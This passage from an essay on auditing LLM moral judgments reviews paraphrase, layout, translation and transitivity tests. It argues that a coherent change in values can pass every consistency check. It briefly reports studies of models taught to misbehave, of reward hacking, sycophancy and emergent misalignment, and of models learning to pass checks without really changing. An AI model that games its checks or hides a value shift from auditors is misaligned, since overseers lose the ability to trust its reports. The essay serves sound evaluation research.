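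Flip rates for point-of-view changes clearly exceed the floor by either calculation, but the cause of those flips is harder to identify. The rewritten stories came with a different question and different answer labels. The original prompt used the forum's abbreviations, while the third-person prompt asked whether "the main person" was at fault. Oh and Demberg found that labels alone can change moral verdicts. The first-person rewrite kept the same narrator, yet verdicts still flipped in 21.3% of cases, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite. Much of the apparent effect of perspective may therefore come from the new labels or the missing forum language.

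Rewording flipped verdicts more often when the model was already unsure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original dilemmas 15 times each, and the more a model's verdicts varied across these runs, the more often they flipped under rewording. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone were much less stable than verdicts that blamed the other party.

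### Persuasion cues and prompt layout

The persuasion cues moved verdicts in a consistent direction, though not always the expected one. Adding a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" also raised it, by 1.9 points. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when he ended by asking whether he was at fault, but three of the four blamed him when he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead.

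These flips may not be mistakes. If most people who know the situation think the narrator overreacted, that is some evidence that he did. A narrator who stops asking whether he was wrong also seems less open to criticism, which may affect how one judges him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that the cues mix new evidence with rhetoric. The flip rate for persuasion cues therefore measures how much the model responds to them, and an auditor shouldn't add it to the count of inconsistencies.

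The researchers also changed the layout of the prompt while keeping the story the same, using a sample of 1,200 texts. In one layout the model gave its verdict before its explanation, in another it gave the explanation first, and in a third it received the instructions in the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation. Verdicts under different structured layouts agreed only 67.6% of the time. On the original stories alone, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. Four models trained to reason at length before answering did little better, with an overall flip rate of 19.4% on the same sample.

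Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that layout matters more than anything in the story. The comparison is not quite fair, because they tested layout on a sample of 1,200 texts chosen to contain equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set of dilemmas, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable. The sample therefore has a larger share of unstable cases than the set they used to measure rewording. Still, the layout has to stay the same across all variants, or its effect will hide that of small edits.

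### Tests that found stable verdicts

Newer models have done better on plain paraphrases, although the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, ten pairs of differently worded but equivalent scenarios, with reasoning switched on and off. Every model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs. Qwen3.5 did so in all ten, with and without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in all ten without reasoning and in nine with it.

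Ten pairs is a very small sample, and Madur puts the margin of error at about 20 percentage points. A model that flips its verdict on 26% of such pairs would have about a 5% chance of showing no flips in ten, so the result is compatible with a flip rate as high as the one van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for changes of point of view.

A larger test uses ProtectionBench, a set of 285 questions about what to attend to first when a person or animal is in little danger and an object is about to be damaged. In one, a dog stands safely in shallow water where an e-book reader is lying. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, had a model rewrite every question. Two judge models compared each rewrite with its original, and the researchers dropped any rewrite if either judge found a change of meaning, a lost constraint, unnatural English or too little rewording. The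 researchers read 50 of the remaining 262 rewrites and found no change of meaning.

Four current models answered each rewrite four times. The share of answers that put the person or animal first changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. For one model, Jev 1.13, the margin of error was so wide that the true change could have been anywhere from a 22-point fall to a 10-point rise.

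The researchers compared overall rates and did not count how many individual answers changed. If rewording switched 10% of the answers from the dog to the e-book reader and another 10% the other way, a fifth of the answers would change but the overall rate would stay the same. The test gives good evidence that paraphrasing doesn't shift most of these models' answers strongly in one direction. An auditor looking for unstable judgments needs to know whether each verdict stays the same, and the test gives much weaker evidence of that.

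### Distractors and translation

A distractor test adds irrelevant text before a dilemma without changing the dilemma's wording. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used short passages on subjects such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. In dilemmas with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them, unpleasant passages lowered a small Llama model's average probability of choosing that option by over 30 percentage points.

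That figure compares an unpleasant passage with no passage at all. Every kind of passage, even a pleasant one, lowered the Llama model's score. When the comparison was a neutral passage, the largest average drop for any model was a little over 10 points, so much of the original figure may come from adding any text at all. The larger GPT-4.1 showed no significant change when it judged other people's conduct. Turning on reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant context increased it in two models.

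Translation changes every word of a case but is meant to keep its content. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave nine models 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection, each in English and Chinese. They separately varied the language of the story and the language in which the model reasoned. The largest share of verdicts that flipped between conditions ranged from 16% to 37%, depending on the model. They ran each condition only once, at the least random setting, so they could not measure how many of these flips were noise.

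On average, changing the reasoning language moved the share of verdicts against the narrator by about 7 percentage points, and changing the story's language moved it by about 3.5. Yet both changes flipped similar numbers of individual verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas, so translating the story must have produced more flips in opposite directions, which cancel out in the average. Li, Kang and De Bie found that each model ranked moral considerations in much the same order across languages, but its severity changed. Google Translate gave the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the translations themselves were at fault.

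*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that such flips are not adaptation to local norms. The researchers tested 13 open models in six languages on dilemmas that speakers of each language had also judged. Agreement with those speakers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi. If the models had been adapting to each community, the scores should have been closer together.

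### Why the results differ

The size of the edit explains part of the spread. Adding a remark about the weather leaves nearly all of a text intact, while translating or retelling it replaces most of the words. In tests on other language tasks, failure rates also vary with the edit. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 such tests on three models, using 36 rules about how answers to related inputs should compare. The average failure rate was 18%, but for individual rules it reached 80%. A test can also change more than the wording. In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a text-only summary of moral choices with the full scenes, including images and dialogue, from a video game in which the model played an android. Nine of the twelve models behaved significantly differently between the two versions.

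Charged wording can affect some models much more than others. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models chose which of two people should receive medical treatment, then received new information about the two people in either neutral or moralized terms. With moralized wording, GPT-5-mini changed its choice almost every time. GPT-5.2 changed its choice about twice as often as with neutral wording when the information was about wealth, but no more often when it was about caring for others.

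The flip rate depends as much on the choice of seeds as on the edits. A set of easy cases will show few flips whatever the edit, while a set chosen for close calls will show many. The number of possible verdicts also affects the rate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva offered five, so a move from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault" counted as a flip. Madur's test, which offered two, would have missed many such moves.

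Newer models may also change their verdicts less often when a case is reworded, but the studies can't show whether they do, because none gave the same variants to older and newer models. A published flip rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for another model or another set of cases.

### Moral irrelevance is itself a moral judgment

The check assumes that the edit is morally irrelevant. Someone has to decide that, which takes the kind of moral judgment the audit was meant to avoid. Shaw and colleagues removed passages about extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse a person from ordinary duties. They still call moral irrelevance "highly subjective and contextual" and do not guarantee it for the passages they kept.

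The problem affects even small edits. In one case from the Reddit study, removing a supposedly non-essential sentence from a post about body image flipped the verdicts of at least three models. The sentence gave the narrator's age, height and weight. Some people would say those details affect how one should judge a remark about someone's body, and they would regard the flips as sensible.

The objection is strongest when the narrator changes. Someone describing their own quarrel has an interest in how it looks, so a careful reader allows for what they may have left out. A neutral third-person account suggests that the facts are established. The two accounts can justify different verdicts on the same events because they give the reader different reasons to trust the description. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a new point of view can change how clearly a person's intentions come across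 and how close the reader feels to that person.

The objection is sound, but it applies more to some edits than others. People who disagree about whether the doctor may break a confidence will almost all agree that the day of the week is irrelevant, so a verdict that flips when only the weekday changes shows a fault, whatever the doctor should do. People don't agree in the same way that a change of narrator is irrelevant. An auditor should therefore report a separate flip rate for each kind of edit and say how widely people would accept that the edit is irrelevant. A combined rate would mix clear faults with defensible responses.

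A contested edit can still be useful if the auditor replaces the rule "the verdict must stay the same" with a weaker one. If both parties to a quarrel give honest accounts of the same events, a model may judge the accounts somewhat differently, but it should not blame the other party both times. The model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) sided with whichever party was narrating in about 45% of cases, which is hard to defend as sensitivity to who is speaking.

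Auditors could also show the two versions to separate groups of people and see whether their verdicts differ. If people's verdicts shift as much as the model's, the edit probably carries some information, or else people share the model's bias. Shared bias is possible because psychologists have reported that smells and background noise affect human moral behaviour. The comparison can reveal that an edit is less neutral than its author thought, but it can't prove that the edit is irrelevant.

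### The neighbourhood of the seed cases

A paraphrase check tests a model on the seed cases and texts close to them. In the earlier example of a model that weighs harm to animals, an auditor could reword the three-animal case a hundred times and learn a lot about the verdict at N = 3, but nothing about the verdict at N = 8, because rewording doesn't change the number of animals.

The same limit applies to large studies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested more than 32,000 variants, but these cover only 2,939 conflicts, all from one English-language forum and nearly all between people who know each other. The results don't show how stable the models' verdicts are on medical triage or the treatment of animals.

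Variants of one seed also tend to flip together, so they add less information than their number suggests. Suppose an auditor writes 11 variants for each of 100 seeds, and the correlation between flips on the same seed is 0.3. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the effective number of independent variants is

1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 275.

The ProtectionBench rewrites come from only 34 basic situations, and the researchers calculated their margins of error from those 34. This is one reason the margin for Jev 1.13 is so wide despite 262 questions.

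Once each seed has a few variants of every important kind, an auditor with a fixed budget will usually learn more by adding new seeds than by rewording the existing ones further. The new seeds should differ in subject and in the values at stake, and enough of them should be close calls for the model.

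## Checking whether verdicts contradict one another

Rewording a dilemma tests only the verdict on that dilemma. Verdicts on different dilemmas can conflict, so an auditor can also compare each new case with many others.

The simplest logical rule is that "worse than" is normally transitive, so if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Suppose a model judges that lying to a patient is worse than gossiping about one, that gossiping is worse than ignoring a patient's calls, and that ignoring the calls is worse than lying. These verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking of the three acts fits all of them.

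Stated obligations can conflict too. A model might answer in one conversation that the doctor in the earlier example must warn people of the infection, and in another that the doctor has no duty to. A general principle can also conflict with a verdict on a case. A model might state that doctors may break a confidence only to prevent a death, then approve of breaking one over a nonfatal infection. All three checks test for conflicts in the content of the verdicts, whereas the clashes between "approve" and "oppose" described earlier came largely from the form of the question.

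### Ranking seven kinds of wrongdoing

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested transitivity with seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The principles come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory about the values people hold. They described violations of these principles in one sentence each. In two of the most severe examples, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and a US ambassador in Britain jokes about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

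Each model compared seven violations in all 21 possible pairs, choosing the morally worse violation in each pair. The researchers used six groups of seven violations, from the most to the least severe, and presented the pairs in each group in two orders, which made 12 vignette sets for each model and 60 for the five models. They read off the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the start of its reply instead of collecting many answers. An identical prompt returns the same probabilities every time, so there is no sampling noise. But the method works only with reasoning switched off, and it can't be used on models such as Claude that don't provide these probabilities.

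When choices are given as probabilities instead of single answers, the definition of transitivity has to allow for some variation. Wasson and colleagues used three definitions. The weak utility model requires a single ranking that the choices follow at least half the time on every pair. The high certainty model raises this to 90%. The general random utility model allows several rankings, as if the system drew one at random for each choice, but some fixed mixture of them must produce all the observed probabilities. The following invented examples show how the three definitions differ.

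| A chosen over B | B chosen over C | A chosen over C | One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | pass | pass | pass |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | pass | fail | fail |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | fail | fail | pass |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | fail | fail | fail |

In the second row, every ranking in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, so the third figure would be 100%. In the third row, the more frequent choices form a cycle, so no single ranking fits. A mixture fits if it uses A-B-C 40% of the time and B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A 20% of the time each.

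Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking at the 50% threshold, 8 at the 90% threshold, and 13 fitted a mixture. GPT-5.2 did best, passing 10 of its 12 sets at the 50% threshold, 6 at the 90% threshold and 5 on the mixture test. DeepSeek V3.2 passed 9 at the lower threshold but none at the higher one, so its choices usually followed a ranking, but only weakly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed no sets at the 90% threshold or on the mixture test.

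These figures need a baseline. A model that chose at random could produce 2²¹ = 2,097,152 patterns of choices over the 21 pairs, of which only 7! = 5,040 are perfect rankings. The chance of a perfect ranking is therefore

7!/2²¹ ≈ 0.24%.

Random choices would also contain many cycles. Seven violations form 35 triples, and two of the eight possible patterns for each triple are cycles, so random choices would average 35 × 2/8 = 8.75 cyclic triples per set. At the lower threshold, about 0.14 sets out of 60 would be expected to fit a single ranking by chance. In fact 36 did, so the choices are far from random. A set that failed may still be nearly orderly, since a single cycle is enough to fail it.

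But a model can pass a transitivity test without weighing moral values. If the prompts always present the violations in the order of a fixed list, a model that always picks the first option will reproduce that list as a perfectly transitive ranking. Wasson and colleagues treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing values, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* likewise scores consistency and validity separately.

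### Rankings that depend on order and averaging

Swapping the order of the two options in every pair should leave the ranking unchanged. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group, it changed the ranking or the cycles. In 8 of the 30, it changed whether a single ranking fitted the verdicts. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked a woman swerving to run over a squirrel, a violation of physical care, as the worst of the seven violations in one group, but second to last after the swap.

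Even a low rate of reversals can change 26 out of 30 rankings, because a ranking counts as changed if even one pair reverses. If each of the 21 pairs reversed independently 9% of the time, only 0.91²¹ ≈ 14% of the rankings would stay the same, close to the 4 in 30 that did. An auditor should report how many pairs reverse as well as how many rankings change.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, as many studies do. For four of the five models, the averages fitted both a single ranking at the 50% threshold and a mixture of rankings. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averages, though it had failed on all 12 individual sets. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

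An invented example shows how averaging can produce a ranking that neither set contains.

| | A chosen over B | B chosen over C | A chosen over C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 30% | cycle |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% | cycle in the other direction |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 60% | ranking A-B-C |

Both sets fail all three tests, but their average passes the 50% test and the mixture test. Averaging sets that fit a mixture always gives another set that fits one, so averaging can hide a failure of the mixture test but can't create one. In the single-ranking test, averaging can hide a failure or create one. Betz and Richardson (2022) explain why language models contradict themselves by pointing out that combined judgments can be inconsistent even when every individual set is consistent.

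Averaging over both orders helps cancel position bias. But Wasson and colleagues averaged over the orders and the severity groups in one step, which makes it unclear how much of the tidy ranking comes from cancelling position bias and how much from mixing different offences. Averaging the two orders within each severity group, then testing each group separately, would help separate the two effects.

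Some scoring methods produce a ranking even when the choices contradict one another. Mahajan and colleagues used Elo ratings, which were devised for chess players, to compare models' stated values with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values that supported it and a loss for the values that supported the alternative. The final ratings ranked all 16 values, but they would have done so even if the choices ran in cycles, so an auditor who uses Elo ratings needs to check for cycles first.

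People in every group rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations, so the models may also have ranked the particular acts and not the principles behind them. This doesn't affect the transitivity test, which only checks whether any ranking fits the verdicts. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) tested models on the broad human values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and reports cycles in nearly all the models. One recurring cycle involved self-direction, conformity and stimulation. The study attributes the cycles to cues in particular contexts. If that is right, the models may have been comparing something slightly different each time, even though the names of the values stayed the same.

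### Contradictory obligations in free text

Most advice consists of paragraphs with conditions and reservations, which are harder for an auditor to compare than a choice between "1" and "2". In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) translated such answers into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is necessary or possible. Its branch for moral statements, deontic logic, adds symbols for "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden". If one answer translates as "lying is forbidden here" and another as "lying is permissible here", an auditor can derive the contradiction by applying the rules of the logic.

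The researchers wrote four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is, and her child tells her that he is at the shop, although he died five years ago. For each scenario they wrote three prompts that appealed to duty, three that appealed to consequences and three that appealed to character. Three small open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, answered each prompt. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the 108 answers. The researchers then compared the answers that shared a model, a scenario and a moral approach. Each group had three answers, which made three pairs.

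The paper's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes only from the dementia case under the duty prompts, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and approaches, the tables add up to 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

Many of these contradictions depend on the translation. Llama's three answers to the duty prompts about the dementia case accounted for three of the seven conflicts. In one answer, whether the lie was right depended on "the motivations and consequences". In another, it depended on the child's motivations and the mother's needs and circumstances. The translation turned each "depends on" into "if and only if", and the researchers treated the results as incompatible definitions. But "R if and only if X" and "R if and only if Y" don't contradict each other, and together imply only that X and Y are both true or both false. In ordinary English, the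 two answers list overlapping considerations.

Two more of the seven conflicts came from GPT-OSS-20B and concerned Kant's ethics. The model wrote in one answer that a strict Kantian would forbid any lie, and in another that Kantian ethics can permit one when a person can no longer understand the truth. All three of its answers still favoured the comforting lie.

The prompts also differed in more than their wording. In one, the question "Is this morally correct?" followed a suggestion that the lie violated a universal duty, so "this" meant the lie. In another, the same question followed a suggestion that telling the truth put a rule above protecting a vulnerable person, so "this" meant telling the truth. Nokhiz and colleagues also collected only one answer per prompt, so they couldn't measure how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

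Some of the conflicts are harder to dismiss. In another scenario, a hospital director chooses between palliative care for ten dying children and a clinic that would save fifty adults a year. Llama wrote in one answer that funding the children's care disregards the inherent value of human life, and in another that it respects the children's inherent dignity and worth. These evaluations conflict even without being translated into logic.

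An auditor can avoid most of these translation problems by having a judge model record only whether each free-text answer treats a named act as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, or gives no verdict. A simple program can then look for contradictions between these labels. This method misses conflicts between reasons but catches those that would change what a person does. People should still read a sample of the flagged contradictions, because two answers may concern slightly different acts.

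### Professed principles and particular verdicts

To test a principle against cases, the auditor asks the model for the principle, works out what it implies for each case, and compares this with the verdict the model gives in a fresh conversation. If both questions come up in the same conversation, the model may adjust its second answer to match the first.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, did this with 23 general questions, each followed by several specific cases. They asked each general question in ten paraphrases, to estimate how often the model endorsed the principle, and measured the deviation

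D = |share of cases decided by the principle − share of paraphrases endorsing it|.

A model that endorses a principle 90% of the time but follows it in half the cases has a D of 0.4. D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now superseded. For the moral questions alone, it was 0.241 and 0.423, respectively.

But not every deviation is a contradiction. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the first case that followed, a self-driving car could swerve and hit one person instead of five. In the second, swerving would kill two. A model could accept the first sacrifice and reject the second without contradicting itself, because the principle it endorsed doesn't cover the second case. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the cases that followed, the model had to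 choose a partner while playing a character. The character could choose differently without contradicting the model's belief about people in general.

Exceptions cause a similar problem. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that adding context to a scenario made nearly all the models more willing to break a rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, context about consequences had the largest effect, followed by emotional and relational context. Such a shift would be inconsistent if the model had endorsed the rule without exceptions, but not if it had endorsed it "other things being equal". Almost no verdict can contradict a principle that vague, so the auditor should ask the model to state its exceptions before showing it any cases.

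*Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the research group MINT, reports that Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete acts. The models answered each questionnaire fairly consistently, but their abstract values explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their concrete judgments. The figure for people was higher but still low, at 17% to 38%, so an auditor shouldn't expect even a sensible judge's abstract values to match its concrete judgments closely.

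A stricter version of the test uses the same case twice. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares how a model judges an act as an outside observer with what it does as the agent in a matching scenario. A model can judge an act wrong and then perform it, and the auditor can identify that contradiction without having to work out what a principle implies.

### Criticism until the answer stops changing

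An auditor can also ask a model to find fault with its own answers. *Oops, Did I Just Say That?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a process called suggest-critique-reflect, in which the model makes a suggestion, criticises it and then reflects on the criticism. This automates the judgment of whether a suggestion is unethical, which often takes a human expert. The researchers used the process to judge suggestions from seven models across a large set of realistic moral scenarios, and counted 109,824 unethical ones. A later version, published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), treats reflective equilibrium as repeated criticism until the answers stop changing.

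*ProMoral-Bench* (2026) uses a similar loop and includes the prompts. The model first decides whether a behaviour is socially acceptable. It then gets a prompt to "find mistakes" in its answer, followed by one to refine the response. The loop ends when the verdict and the model's stated confidence stop changing, or after three rounds.

Settling is weak evidence of a considered judgment. Suppose a model picks one of two verdicts at random in every round, and the loop stops as soon as two successive verdicts agree. The chance that this happens within three rounds is

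1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%.

To check whether the loop's results are stable, the auditor has to run it several times from the beginning and compare the final verdicts.

The comparison with reflective equilibrium is also loose. Rawls's method fits principles to judgments about many cases, but a loop that handles one case at a time never has to reconcile its verdicts on different cases. It could return "permissible" for a doctor who breaks a confidence and "wrong" for a lawyer who does so in the same circumstances.

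The loop also depends on the quality of the criticism. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), one copy of a model looked for counterexamples to a definition, such as that of "friend", and another copy repaired the definition. Five human experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid, as did Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested. The game didn't test moral verdicts, but a model that accepts bad objections to its definitions may also give up a sound verdict for a bad reason.

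Betz and Richardson retrained a model on its own judgments, using a procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium. This reduced the logical incoherence among its beliefs. But the retrained model is a new version, so an audit would need to test its verdicts too.

### Whether inconsistency is a fault

All of these checks assume that consistent verdicts are better than inconsistent ones. The usual argument is that like cases deserve like treatment, so favouring one of two patients who differ in no relevant way is arbitrary. Another is that nobody can follow contradictory advice. Wasson and colleagues also mention the "money pump", in which someone whose preferences form a cycle pays a little for each of a series of trades, because each looks like an improvement, and ends up with the original item and less money.

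The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that conflicting obligations don't show that a person's principles are inconsistent. Marcus imagined a card game in which two players each turn up a card. Black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but such a pair may never come up. Marcus called a set of rules consistent if everyone can obey all of them in some possible situation. By that standard, "keep your patients' confidences" and "warn people in danger" are consistent principles, even though a doctor may be unable to follow both.

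Critics reply that a genuine dilemma leads to a contradiction. Suppose that A and B are each obligatory but nobody can do both. If two obligations always combine into one, then doing both is obligatory. If "ought" implies "can", it must be possible to do both, which contradicts the supposition. Bernard Williams avoided the contradiction by denying that obligations always combine. On W. D. Ross's view, the doctor has two "prima facie" duties, which count in favour of an act without settling whether to do it, and ought to do only the weightier one.

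An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute. If one answer is that the doctor must keep the confidence and another is that the doctor must warn the others, the two may express a dilemma, and the auditor can then ask what the doctor should do all things considered. But if one answer is that the doctor must warn the others and another is that the doctor has no duty to, they contradict each other on Marcus's view too. Marcus's definition is also too weak as a standard for good advice, because principles that conflict every day would still count as consistent if they could all be obeyed in some imaginable world.

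Larry Temkin has challenged the transitivity of "better than". Compared with two years of torture, a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long seems worse, and a slightly milder one that lasts twice as long again seems worse still. After 30 such steps, the pain is a mild discomfort that lasts more than two billion years. Yet many people would judge that discomfort better than the two years of torture. If all these judgments are correct, "worse than" forms a cycle. Temkin explains this by arguing that the factors that matter can depend on which two options are being compared. Duration may matter greatly between two similar pains but hardly at all between torture and a mild discomfort.

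John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of any comparative, such as "taller than", so at least one of the judgments must be false. The last judgment may well be the false one, because nobody can imagine two billion years of anything, and intuitions about such numbers deserve little trust. Others would reject one of the earlier steps.

Temkin's argument is only a limited defence of the cycles that Wasson and colleagues found. To defend a cycle among stray cats, graffiti and disloyal jokes, someone would have to name a consideration that matters in one pair but not in another. There might be one, and Wasson and colleagues accept that a model could reasonably rank the principles differently in different contexts. But nobody can defend a ranking that changes because the options swapped places, so an auditor should count such changes as faults and review other cycles individually.

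Brand Ballard (2003), in *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*, considers the possibility that the morality most people share contains inconsistencies, in which case reflective equilibrium may require revising it more than many ethicists admit. If so, a model trained on human writing could reproduce ordinary moral thinking accurately and still fail a logical check. However, Wasson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which human moral judgments were transitive once the analysis allowed for ordinary variation in people's choices. People do still change their verdicts depending on the order and wording of questions.

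## Why a consistent model may still have changed its values

Consistency checks detect a change in a model's verdicts only if the change affects how those verdicts relate to one another. An update that shifts many verdicts together can leave those relations intact.

### How a coherent change passes every check

Let f(x) be the old version's verdict on case x. Suppose that after an update the model judges each case x as the old version would have judged some other case, T(x), so that the new verdict is f′(x) = f(T(x)). Now take any check in which a relation P between two cases requires a relation Q between their verdicts. Suppose the old version passes the check, and T preserves P, meaning that whenever P holds of two cases it also holds of the cases T turns them into. Then

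P(x₁, x₂) ⇒ P(T(x₁), T(x₂)) ⇒ Q(f(T(x₁)), f(T(x₂))).

The last expression is the same as Q(f′(x₁), f′(x₂)), so the new version passes too.

The model described earlier, which weighs harm to animals, changed in this way. When the weight of each animal fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the model began to judge harm to N animals as it had judged harm to N/5. Dividing by five doesn't change which of two experiments harms more animals, so the new version still never condemns the smaller harm while permitting the larger. Its ranking of harms is still transitive, and rewording a case doesn't change the verdict because N stays the same. The new version passes all these checks even though every verdict from N = 3 to N = 10 has reversed.

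The argument also applies to models that aren't perfectly consistent. The new version fails a check only where the old version failed it on the transformed cases, so the failure rate may hardly change. But the change in values has to be thorough. Suppose the old version also gave the principle that an experiment may harm at most two animals. If the new version gives the same principle, it contradicts its verdict on three animals, and an auditor can detect this. If the update also raises the stated limit to ten, the contradiction disappears.

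A model can have many coherent positions to move between. In the simulation by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, a case is a list of yes/no features, and a rule accepts every case that differs from a central one in no more than a set number of features. They count (n − 1) × 2ⁿ rules for n features, leaving out those that accept everything or nothing. Five features give 128 rules, each of which sorts all 32 cases without conflict. Suppose two anchors require a rule to accept the case with all five features and reject the case with none. Twenty-nine rules meet both requirements, so a reasoner could switch between them without failing an anchor or becoming inconsistent.

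### Consistency as a training target

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind, shows how a model can be consistent without having good judgment. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both duties in each one. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the answers in pairs for the quality of their arguments, and training rewarded the winning answers. The researchers tested the model on other material before and after training.

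| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

A developer who looked at only the first row would conclude that the model had become a better judge. The improvement in that row was also limited to the kind of task that training rewarded. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preference depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

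The experiment is weaker evidence about value drift than about consistency. It doesn't show one coherent set of values replacing another, since the rate of siding with the narrator barely changed. Siding with both parties to the same quarrel is also inconsistent, so a wider set of consistency checks would have revealed it, though not the drop in accuracy on fables. The fables test whether a model can interpret a story, which is quite different from judging a hard case. The researchers trained only one size of model and ran each training setup once, although two variants of the setup produced the same split between consistency and judgment.

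Some researchers nevertheless want developers to train models for consistency. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many faults, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, appear only when someone compares several answers. They would add a consistency score to the usual training score rather than replace it, because consistency alone has trivial solutions. For example, a model that called every act permissible would never contradict itself.

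In experiments on mathematics, models trained without an outside standard have lost accuracy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model earned rewards for agreeing with its own majority answer. After long training, the reward jumped and accuracy on new problems collapsed, because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a model that evaluated its own solutions. Supplying the correct answer for 1% of the problems prevented that collapse.

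Anchors might stabilise moral training in the same way, but the comparison is limited because every problem in those experiments had a correct answer, and the method that solves one problem often solves another. In the animal example, training on both anchors would still not determine the verdict at N = 5.

Consistency training can also strengthen a fault that is already stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven training methods to 108 models they had taught to misbehave. The best methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and usually rose in the others.

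Africa and Mani predicted that pressure towards consistency would remove behaviour that varies between samples and reinforce behaviour that doesn't. Their results only partly fit this prediction, because retraining a model on its own answers, without selecting the consistent ones, explained much of the improvement. If the prediction holds for moral verdicts, consistency training after an update could entrench a new verdict that nobody chose. Either way, an auditor should find out which checks the developer trained on and rely on others, because a model can learn to pass a check without changing in the way the check was meant to measure.

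### Extending settled verdicts to new cases

The best reply to the argument from coherent change is that an auditor can combine consistency checks with settled cases. Some relations between cases let the auditor extend a settled verdict to cases outside the fixed set. The most useful is dominance: if one act is wrong, and a second is worse in one respect and no better in any other, the second is wrong too.

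A chain of such steps might start from an anchor about a doctor who gossips.

| Case | Compared with the case before | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor tells a neighbour about a patient's infection, as gossip | (anchor) | wrong |
| The doctor had also promised the patient to tell nobody | worse: it breaks a promise | wrong |
| The patient also loses a job because of the gossip | worse: it does more harm | wrong |
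| The neighbour has also been exposed to the infection and can now get treatment | better in one respect | none follows |

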